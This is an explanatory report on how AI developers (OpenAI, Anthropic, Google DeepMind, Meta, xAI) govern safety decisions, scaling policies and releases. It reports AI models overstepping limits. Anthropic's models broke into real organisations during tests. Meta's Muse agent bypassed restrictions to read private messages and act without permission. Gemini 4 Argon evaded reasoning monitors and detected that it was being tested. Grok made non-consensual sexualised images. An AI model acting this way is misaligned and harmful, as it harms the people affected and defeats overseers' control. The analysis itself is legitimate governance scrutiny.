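Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an approved engineer might say that a monitor was switched off for a week during training. If Apollo can verify this in the logs, it can report it, subject to redaction. If it has no access to those logs, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the story. OpenAI may decline, and Apollo can then say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. Readers would learn that something was missing, but probably not that the monitor was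 off. The rule usefully keeps gossip and honest mistakes out of a published report, but it works fairly only if assessors can see the records they need to check statements themselves.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo and Transluce are allowed to tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions. METR and Redwood were not allowed to do this in the summer, so the terms have improved in this respect.

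The ban on publishing Transluce's results for internal-only models is a bigger obstacle. Employees' most serious doubts concern unreleased systems, and Transluce may study at least one of them, but the public will read only about models already on sale. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the unpublished results. The committee can halt a release, so these findings could still prevent harm, but outsiders would have to trust it to act on them.

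A court could obtain more information than any assessor. In the week of the announcement, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If the case proceeds, his lawyers can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce internal documents and to order employees to testify under oath, with or without the company's approval.

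## Anthropic's scaling policy and the people who enforce it

Anthropic's seven co-founders left OpenAI in 2020 and have since presented their company as the more careful developer. OpenAI leaves launch decisions to its chief executive or his designate, but Anthropic requires a second person, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), to agree. The RSO is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's safety framework.

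### Who approves a model

Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its specialists assess how the models could contribute to a catastrophe, and other employees look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training and release. The RSO also approves relevant decisions about individual models, reviews major contracts, monitors whether the work has enough resources and decides how to interpret the policy.

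On paper the RSO is stronger than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only recommend. But Anthropic did not specify in the policy what happens if the two executives disagree, how long the officer serves or who can dismiss them. In October 2024 it gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Colleagues cannot easily push a co-founder aside, but a chief scientist also wants research to advance, a conflict Amelia Glaese also faces at OpenAI.

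The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that holds Anthropic to its mission, normally receive a Risk Report after the two executives have approved it. The board and the trust must also approve the report when Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that its models add little to dangers other companies already create. This extra check makes sense because a company could use that argument to justify releasing almost anything. Its weakness is that Anthropic did not specify who decides whether the argument played a major role, and the executives who sign the report have an interest in finding that it did not.

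In April 2026, Anthropic authorised the Trust to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, and promised to brief it regularly (Anthropic, 2026).

### The Trust after the stock-market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The buyers got very little control. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the Trust holds a single share that elects four of the seven directors. The trustees can also remove those four. They cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but they could replace the four directors with people who would dismiss him.

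The seven co-founders control another special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. A majority of the seven decides how to use it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. An investment fund that thought the safety staff cost too much could therefore not vote in a new board, though the staff have no such protection from the founders.

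*Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard, describes one way the Trust's power works against independence. Because the Trust controls a majority of the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from having an independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic used the exemption to give a seat on that committee to its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister.

The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Novartis has to show regulators that its drugs are safe before it can sell them. According to Anthropic, the Trust also appointed Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, in 2026. David Robinson felt that OpenAI lacked this kind of experience, but he wanted it among the people doing the work. Trustees and directors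 see that work only through reports.

No public record shows how the trustees would behave in a serious dispute with the founders. The financial pressure on everyone involved has grown. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, so the payments due within 12 months slightly exceed a year's revenue at the current rate. With $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the share sale, the company can afford a delay of several weeks. A pause of a year or two would be harder to afford, because Anthropic would be paying for chips without the new products that were supposed to cover the cost.

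### Reporting a breach

Employees who think Anthropic is breaking its policy can report it anonymously or under their own names. The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* directed anonymous reports to the RSO. Since February 2026, staff have also been able to go to an executive who does not report to the RSO, and complaints about the RSO must also go to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect whoever made the report and update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. OpenAI's exit agreements restricted employees in this way until 2024.

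These written protections are better than those OpenAI's staff appear to have. But the channel deals with breaches of the policy, and version 3.0 contains fewer rules to break. It introduced a public plan for improving safeguards, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". If an employee believes that a launch is dangerous but that the chief executive and the RSO followed every step before approving it, she has no breach to report.

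Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year. The reviewers check whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the procedures worked. In Bromley and Powell's terms, they could find a gap between policy and practice but not a gap between means and ends.

### From a pledge to pause to a conditional one

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, before any other company had issued a framework of this kind. Eleven others have since done so, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter protections for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put the next level's protections in place in time. When it revised the policy in October 2024, it restated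 this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made any delay by Anthropic depend on what its rivals do. This rule applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
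|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence that no rival soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | To match those rivals, delaying if necessary |
| A rival adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
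| Several companies are level and at least one is careless | Nothing about delay |

Anthropic did not list the situation in the last row, which covers every case the other three rows leave out and is the most likely of the four. Even when Anthropic is ahead, its promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Amodei has since written that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

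Anthropic said it made the change because the total danger depends on every developer. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. It admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also said that fixed lists of required controls had proved too rigid.

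Critics object that a pledge to pause matters most when a company's rivals are pressing ahead, because the company has little temptation to continue otherwise. The news site Transformer headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Anthropic's argument is still serious, because a pause by one company may well achieve little. But Anthropic also had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and it could have made the same argument then.

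The timing strengthens the critics' case. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite took effect, Anthropic concluded that its latest model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. The old rules were therefore about to become more demanding when the company replaced them.

A rule that a company can rewrite binds it only while following the rule costs less than rewriting it. If rewriting a rule would cost Anthropic, say, $300 million in lost staff, customers and trust, the company would follow a rule that cost $50 million and rewrite one that cost $2 billion. A company can therefore follow its own rule in many ordinary decisions and still rewrite it in the rare case where following it would be very expensive.

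Anthropic has taken some steps that make its policy harder to rewrite. The board has to approve each change after consulting the Trust, though the Trust has no veto, and the company publishes what it changed. It has also admitted lapses, including a round of tests that it disclosed in 2024 it had completed three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may well be true, but a company with an outside regulator would have had to persuade the regulator. By May 2026 Anthropic had issued eight versions of the policy, four of them that year.

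### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview

The best case for the old policy is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 as the first model with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic applied them as a precaution because evaluators could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon, though they had not established that it could. The protections included stronger security for the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers.

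The chief executive and the RSO had the authority to decide, but the policy had specified well in advance what such a result would require, and staff had been building the classifiers for months. Commercial motives explain only part of the decision. Blocking requests for help with pathogens loses little revenue, because few customers need such help, and it protects the company from blame. But the classifiers use computing power and sometimes block harmless work, and no law at the time required Anthropic to run them.

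Anthropic also made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch required the company to meet it. The standard had previously excluded only attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. After the revision, it excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders and by insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but an employee with deep access is one of the likelier people to steal a model.

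The policy had much less to do with Anthropic's decision in 2026 to give only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a strong ability to find and exploit software flaws. The capability thresholds in version 3.0 cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Evaluators alarmed by the model's hacking ability therefore had no rule to invoke and had to rely on the company's leaders being willing to listen.

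Anthropic also had business reasons to limit the release. Doing so saves scarce computing power, and news that a model is too dangerous for the public is good advertising. There was a good safety reason too, which was to defend customers' software before criminals get similar tools. Because the restriction serves all of these motives, it is weaker evidence of the safety staff's influence than the Opus 4 classifiers are.

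### The July incidents and the August pauses

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that staff had set up incorrectly. Some of the tests dated back to April. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of software for the Python programming language (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

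The incidents exposed the same weakness as the attack on Hugging Face. Version 3.0 sets out who approves Risk Reports and decisions about models, but it doesn't require separate approval for individual tests. A founder's commitment to safety doesn't help if an engineer wrongly believes that a test is isolated from the internet.

In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. Version 3.0 of its scaling policy did not specifically require either step. Self-protection explains both at least as well as principle does, since any company whose models had attacked three outsiders would want to prevent another attack. OpenAI, which has a different structure and a weaker reputation for caution, also paused some of its training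 that month, which suggests that the accidents produced the response more than anything special about Anthropic did.

### The delay to the next model

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text and other data. Amodei wrote that the company had adopted a higher standard for alignment and for securing its models' weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

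Amodei attributed the decision to "we", so readers cannot tell whether the RSO proposed it, the board was involved or safety staff pressed for it. The policy did not clearly require the pause. Anthropic had clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate, and Amodei described the new standard as higher than the one the company was meeting. The six-week pause was therefore voluntary, whereas Anthropic's original policy might have required it to pause for as long as necessary.

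The six-week delay was probably a large sacrifice, since it would use up almost half of a three-month lead over rivals. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. A company that only wanted good publicity could have announced a delay without reassigning its best engineers.

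Several of the measures also serve Anthropic's commercial interests. Anthropic built restricted computing clusters that make its weights harder to steal, and it planned to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A company with no interest in catastrophic risk would want most of these measures too, since a thief could sell its weights to a competitor. Outsiders would also need to know whether the chips and data were ready in November, because a company gives up nothing by delaying a training run that could not have started on time.

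Gangwar reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help improve later ones. This small measure is the hardest to explain commercially, because it slows the research that gives the company its lead and does nothing to protect trade secrets.

Amodei presented the delay alongside proposals for laws that would slow every leading developer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had objected in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. Slowing every developer could preserve Anthropic's lead, but it would also remove the problem Anthropic cited as its reason for dropping the pledge to pause. The proposal is therefore consistent with both selfish and sincere motives.

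Going public has not yet made Anthropic visibly less willing to wait. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the first day of trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and not to give in to business pressure. He announced the delay 11 days later. The company had warned investors in its prospectus that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission.

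### The draft federal bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft law that Anthropic had been sharing with a few congressional offices. It would have required safety frameworks, regular checks by independent evaluators and whistleblower protections. But according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries. The Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal court in Washington to block the model, and no other federal agency could have stopped one on its own.

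Wiblin lists further obstacles: the government would have had to prove that no milder measure would work, the judge would not have deferred to its experts, and each order would have expired after 45 days. That is hardly longer than the delay Anthropic later chose for itself. The draft would also have overridden state rules on published safety plans, independent evaluations and incident reports. Another clause listed the power to halt an imminently dangerous model among those the states would lose, but a drafting gap left the clause without effect.

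The draft drew fierce criticism. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and thought it read as though Anthropic's business interests had won. Charlie Bullock, quoted in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, was more generous. He called the bill fairly reasonable, considered its provisions on auditors' access to information better than the FRONTIER Act's, and said no other leading developer had offered as much.

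Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the draft. Cimino said the draft turned existing proposals into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted. He argued that Congress should override state laws only in return for a strong national standard. He promised to revise the provision on state laws to leave states a larger role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating whether a laboratory can shut down a model.

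There was also a political reason for limiting federal power. Wiblin, one of the draft's critics, accepted that officials in the Trump administration had been very hostile to Anthropic and might extract concessions by using a broad power to stop models. He noted that the bill could have reduced this danger, without making models harder to stop, simply by letting state attorneys general apply to the same court.

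Mathur reports that by the end of November Amodei had gone further, proposing that regulators be able to block a commercial release, and even internal training, if they judged the risks unacceptable. This was an outline rather than a bill, but Anthropic had moved towards its critics in about six weeks. Public anger seems to have been at least part of the reason.

### Whether a safety-minded company gives its safety staff more influence

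Anthropic's founders say they built the company to show that careful development can succeed commercially. If that intention shapes daily work, safety staff should win arguments there that they would lose elsewhere. Zvi, who talks to staff at several laboratories, finds that Anthropic's technical employees feel a stronger sense of responsibility than their counterparts at rivals. But he says much of the company does not share it, and some people expect to muddle through because they consider themselves more competent than their competitors. His sample is informal, but he often criticises Anthropic, so favouritism probably does not explain his findings.

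Recruitment gives employees some leverage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Anthropic's own employees can put the same pressure on Anthropic by leaving.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could kill all humans, and gave up his unvested shares. Zvi considers him the best known of the AI lab employees who have quit in protest and credits him with encouraging others to speak. Coxon evidently thought leaving would achieve more than staying. That does not mean Anthropic ignored its safety staff, because someone who believes the whole industry is moving too fast would have reason to leave even its most careful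 company.

Amodei published his first call for a slowdown within about a week of Coxon's resignation. The first reason he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is how fast AI had advanced since the summer, and that may fully explain the timing. If Coxon did hasten the essay, his resignation had more effect than a complaint through the policy's formal channel could have had, because he was objecting to the pace of the industry and not to a breach of the rules.

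The founders' beliefs probably help the safety staff, who can appeal to a mission that the chief executive has publicly defended for years. But this makes the staff's influence hard to separate from the founders' own. No public account of the costly decisions describes the RSO or an evaluator prevailing over an executive who wanted to go ahead. The draft bill is the clearest case of the company taking a position that many safety advocates opposed, and Wiblin thought that circulating it privately had made it very hard for Anthropic's employees to object.

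## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, committees of senior staff review the most powerful models. Meta reviews its models mostly within its product organisation. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and later merged into his rocket company SpaceX, has had hardly any specialist safety staff.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind described its two main committees in April 2025. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. Its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led the company's responsibility work. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council, which studies the dangers of highly capable systems and recommends precautions.

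The councils' main rulebook is the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google first published in May 2024. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. The September 2025 version covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control. Evaluators also set lower alert thresholds to get a warning before a model reaches a critical level. Staff draw up a response plan when a model crosses an alert threshold. If it reaches a critical level, they write a safety case, which a governance body must find adequate before Google releases the model to the public.

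That is a release gate, and on paper a stronger one than OpenAI's, where the Safety Advisory Group can only advise. But Google did not say clearly who controls it. In the February 2025 version, Google listed the two councils and a Google-wide compliance council as examples of bodies that could approve a response plan, but did not assign the decision to any of them. Google also wrote that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar rules.

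### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025, and within days anyone with a free account could use it. The company published no safety information until 16 April, when it issued a six-page model card. Outside researchers complained that the card contained very little about dangerous abilities. Google published a fuller account at the end of April.

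Google said the March release was "experimental". An executive told TechCrunch that Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. Google's staff may well have understood their own rules that way, and the February framework did tie approval of a safety case to general availability. But free users got the same model whatever Google called it. If a company can postpone a safety report by labeling a release experimental, it has some control over when outsiders can check its safety work.

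Because of the delay, outsiders also had to wait for Google to disclose that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, though it had not reached the critical level. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that it was honouring them and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

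None of this shows that the councils failed to examine the model or that releasing it was dangerous. Google may have followed its internal procedure, but the public could not verify that for three weeks.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google was much more cautious with Gemini 4 Argon. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company announced the model on 30 September 2026 but withheld it from the public. It first gave access to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and the US government. In early testing, Argon had found a flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide that other advanced models had missed, and an attacker could use the same skill to break in. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said that releasing such abilities safely required "a phased approach", according to Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI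 Model Over Safety Concerns*.

The restriction probably put Google at a disadvantage, because OpenAI had already released a rival model, GPT-6 Astra, to the public. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reports that Google gave no date for a wider release. Paying developers and subscribers to its $200-a-month plan would get access next. Google also had reasons to look careful that week. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had signed the White House accord on AI risks the day before, and Anthropic had set a precedent by limiting access to Mythos Preview. The decision is decent evidence that dangerous abilities now affect Google's launches, but no public account describes a council overruling anyone who wanted a faster release.

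Google published far more about Argon than it had about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to 217 pages and includes sections on independent external testing and on whether the model deliberately underperforms. Google had also said it would monitor Argon's reasoning to stop the model from going beyond what a user wanted. Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, concludes from the report that the model can often defeat such monitoring when it has a motive, though it then performs worse on hard tasks. The model also recognises much more often that it is being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring.

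Zvi approved of the length but found many of the scores impossible to interpret. He noticed that Google compared Argon sometimes with one older model and sometimes with another, so that Argon always came out ahead. His complaint about the model card is more relevant to the councils. Google writes there that adversarial testing results "satisfied required launch thresholds", so readers learn that it has a pass mark but get little idea of how demanding it is.

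### A move towards lobbying, and staff who want to speak

Google reorganised its safety staff shortly before the Argon launch. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that the company was moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, closer to its lobbyists. Some people inside Google feared the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models.

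OpenAI had moved its safety staff towards research a month earlier. Google's choice has one advantage, which is that a team outside the laboratory doesn't answer to the person trying to finish the model. But lobbyists have to defend the company, so a reviewer who finds a serious flaw creates a problem for them. In 2020, Timnit Gebru already had to show her paper to Google's policy staff, among others. The laboratory was also changing leadership at the time. Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu was becoming the AI division's senior vice president.

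Two AGI safety researchers at DeepMind announced in September that they had left. Josh Engels left to join METR and wrote that the world needed more time to learn how to align AI systems, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). He said he had enjoyed his job and had turned down offers from OpenAI and Anthropic. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) reports that Bilal Chughtai asked companies to slow down and be more open. Like Jacob Coxon when he resigned from Anthropic, both were mainly judging the whole industry, so their departures are weak evidence of whether Google listened to its safety staff.

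*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that DeepMind employees in London objected in November to legally binding limits on what they could say. They wanted to be free to discuss the risks of AI in public. *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (Spider's Web, 2026) adds that the terms could keep people silent even after they left.

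Any lab needs some confidentiality, because its staff know things that competitors and hackers want. Confidentiality also limits what former staff can say publicly. Engels and Chughtai could say that superintelligence frightened them without revealing any secrets, but a researcher who thought a particular model had passed review too easily would need to describe the tests, which a confidentiality agreement would probably cover.

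Another former employee tried to change Google's policy from inside. The essay *why i left google deepmind* describes a campaign to stop the company from selling cloud services to agencies in the US Department of Homeland Security, after federal officers killed at least two people in January 2026. The campaign grew into an effort to stop Google from signing a military AI deal that would allow autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The author wanted the company's ethical commitments "to hold under pressure". But in 2025 Google had already withdrawn its pledge on weapons and surveillance, the clearest rule the campaigners could have cited.

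### Meta's Responsible AI team and its automated reviews

In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team. Most of its members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI and that the staff would continue to support this work across the company. The change left fewer people whose only job was to find problems, as did the company's dispersal of its civic integrity team in 2020.

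NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers had examined possible harms before an ordinary product update could go out, partly because of a privacy settlement with US regulators. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, listing the risks and the requirements to meet before launch.

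Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that people would still handle new and complex issues. But internal documents NPR had seen showed that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

The plan depends on the questionnaire identifying the difficult cases. Suppose Meta makes 10,000 changes a year, 200 of them are dangerous, and the system correctly sends 90% of those to a human reviewer. Twenty dangerous changes would still launch without review by anyone outside the product team. But reviewers freed from thousands of trivial changes might catch more of the other 180. The weak point is that the people answering the questions want to launch and may not recognise a danger.

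### Approved rules for chatbots and children

Human review at Meta also failed. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal document of more than 200 pages on how the company's chatbots could behave. The rules allowed chatbots to engage children in romantic or sensual conversation but forbade them to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

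Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' signatures. The reviewers either read the passages and accepted them or approved the rules without reading them closely. Both are possible in a document of that length, since a lawyer may check whether a rule is legal and an engineer whether it can work, while each assumes that someone else has asked whether it is right.

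In Bromley and Powell's terms, the gap was between means and ends. The expected reviewers at Meta completed their review, but the resulting rule permitted the harm. An auditor who checked only whether the right departments had signed off would have found nothing wrong.

Some of Meta's safety staff seem to have seen the danger. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in a lawsuit against the company. One employee wrote in 2024 that colleagues had pushed hard for parental controls that could switch the chatbots off, and that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg. Meta said the state had picked its documents selectively, and that Zuckerberg had wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. If the employee's account is accurate, it is strong evidence that safety staff had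 little influence, because they proposed a specific remedy for a risk they had identified and the chief executive overruled them.

Meta changed its approach after the press and politicians became involved. Two weeks after the Reuters report on the rules, the company said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built parental controls.

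### The delay to Muse

Meta's best evidence of restraint is its delay of Muse, an AI agent that can send emails, make payments and book travel. Meta planned to release Muse in April 2026 but launched it in the United States on 8 September. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, said the company had used the time to make Muse more secure, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*.

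A week later Zuckerberg cited the delay in arguing against an industry-wide slowdown. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), he wrote that Meta had not waited for other companies to delay too, and that its decision was "clearly the right thing for people and for us". He argued that customers would reject agents that did not do what they asked, and that companies faced significant liability if their models caused harm. He also said Meta already used independent evaluators in several areas.

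Five months is a long delay for a product at the centre of the company's AI plans, but outsiders cannot tell how much of it was for safety. Shah said that Muse had to meet minimum requirements for performance as well as for safety, security and privacy, and an agent that kept failing would have needed more work even if it had been harmless.

The extra months did not solve the problems. In the week of the launch, employees testing Muse reported that it had uploaded sensitive information without permission, and that one agent had bypassed its restrictions and exposed someone's private photographs. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, complained that it kept logging him out. Meta launched it anyway. Shah said it was impossible to promise there would never be a mistake, but that the company had designed every part of the system to be as safe as possible.

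By November the complaints had become more serious. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* reports that Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by Muse. One employee received bank balances that were not his. Another said Muse had booked a non-refundable holiday rental without permission. A third learned that Muse had read a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she had never connected to it.

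Reuters reproduced the Signal problem with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit. On an Android phone, Muse bypassed Meta's tool for connecting apps and read the message from the phone's notifications, which it had received permission during setup to see. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and tools intended for people with disabilities. The iPhone's system blocked the same requests. Apple then largely closed the laptop route by changing its software, a protection that Meta's review had not supplied.

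Meta called the cases isolated incidents and said it tests its products extensively. It also said that the model had invented many of the messages that seemed to come from other people's accounts, and that the company had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish whether the bank balances were real. The posts show that employees could report faults directly to the team building the agent, but by then more than ten million people had downloaded it.

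Meta's terms of service weaken Zuckerberg's argument about liability because they hold users responsible for what their agents do. If courts enforce those terms, Meta would bear less of the cost of a mistake, and the prospect of lawsuits would give it less reason to delay.

### How many safety staff xAI has had

xAI comes closest of the leading developers to having no safety team. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that for most of 2025 the team had consisted of two or three people, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. CNN had reported a month earlier that three safety employees had recently announced that they were leaving.

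Former xAI employees described a company with little interest in safety. One told The Verge that safety was "a dead org at xAI", according to Futurism's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness*. Another said there was no safety work on the image model or the chatbot, Grok. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports the second person's claim that Musk deliberately made Grok less restricted because he regarded safety measures as censorship. These articles rely on the same few anonymous former employees, who may have been bitter, so they don't independently confirm one another.

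Devin Kim, an engineer who left in September 2025, has made similar claims under his own name. He sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026, alleging that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. Kim says he repeatedly warned that Grok could encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction, according to a summary of the complaint in *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026). After Grok compared itself to Hitler in July 2025, he worked on reassessing its political bias. These are one side's allegations, but a court can test them against xAI's records.

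Musk has defended the lack of a separate safety team. In February 2026 he wrote on X that safety was everyone's job, and that safety departments had no power and existed to calm outsiders. He pointed to Tesla and SpaceX, which he said had safe products without such a team.

Some of the evidence from other companies supports his suspicion of departments without power. His examples of Tesla and SpaceX are less persuasive, because regulators can order Tesla to recall a car and SpaceX needs a licence to launch a rocket, but xAI didn't need a licence to release Grok. Making safety everyone's job also leaves unclear who can stop a release when everyone has other work to do.

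xAI did adopt some of the usual documents. It published a risk management framework in August 2025, about three months after its own deadline. It released Grok 4 that July without a system card and added one the following month.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The total includes pictures of people in swimwear, so it is not a count of illegal images.

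xAI acted in stages. On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of users but let the remaining ones go on making such pictures. Within days, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain and California had opened investigations. On 14 January X said it had stopped all users, including subscribers, from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had generated. X said that it removed illegal material and worked with the police where necessary.

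The new restrictions worked only partly. Reuters journalists later asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and their colleagues, telling it that the people pictured had not consented. It complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second.

A competent safety team would very probably have predicted this. Apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years, and a few hours of testing would have revealed what Grok could do. But CNN's report suggests that prediction was not the main obstacle. Before the scandal, Musk, the most powerful person in the company, had complained at a meeting about existing restrictions on Grok's image generator.

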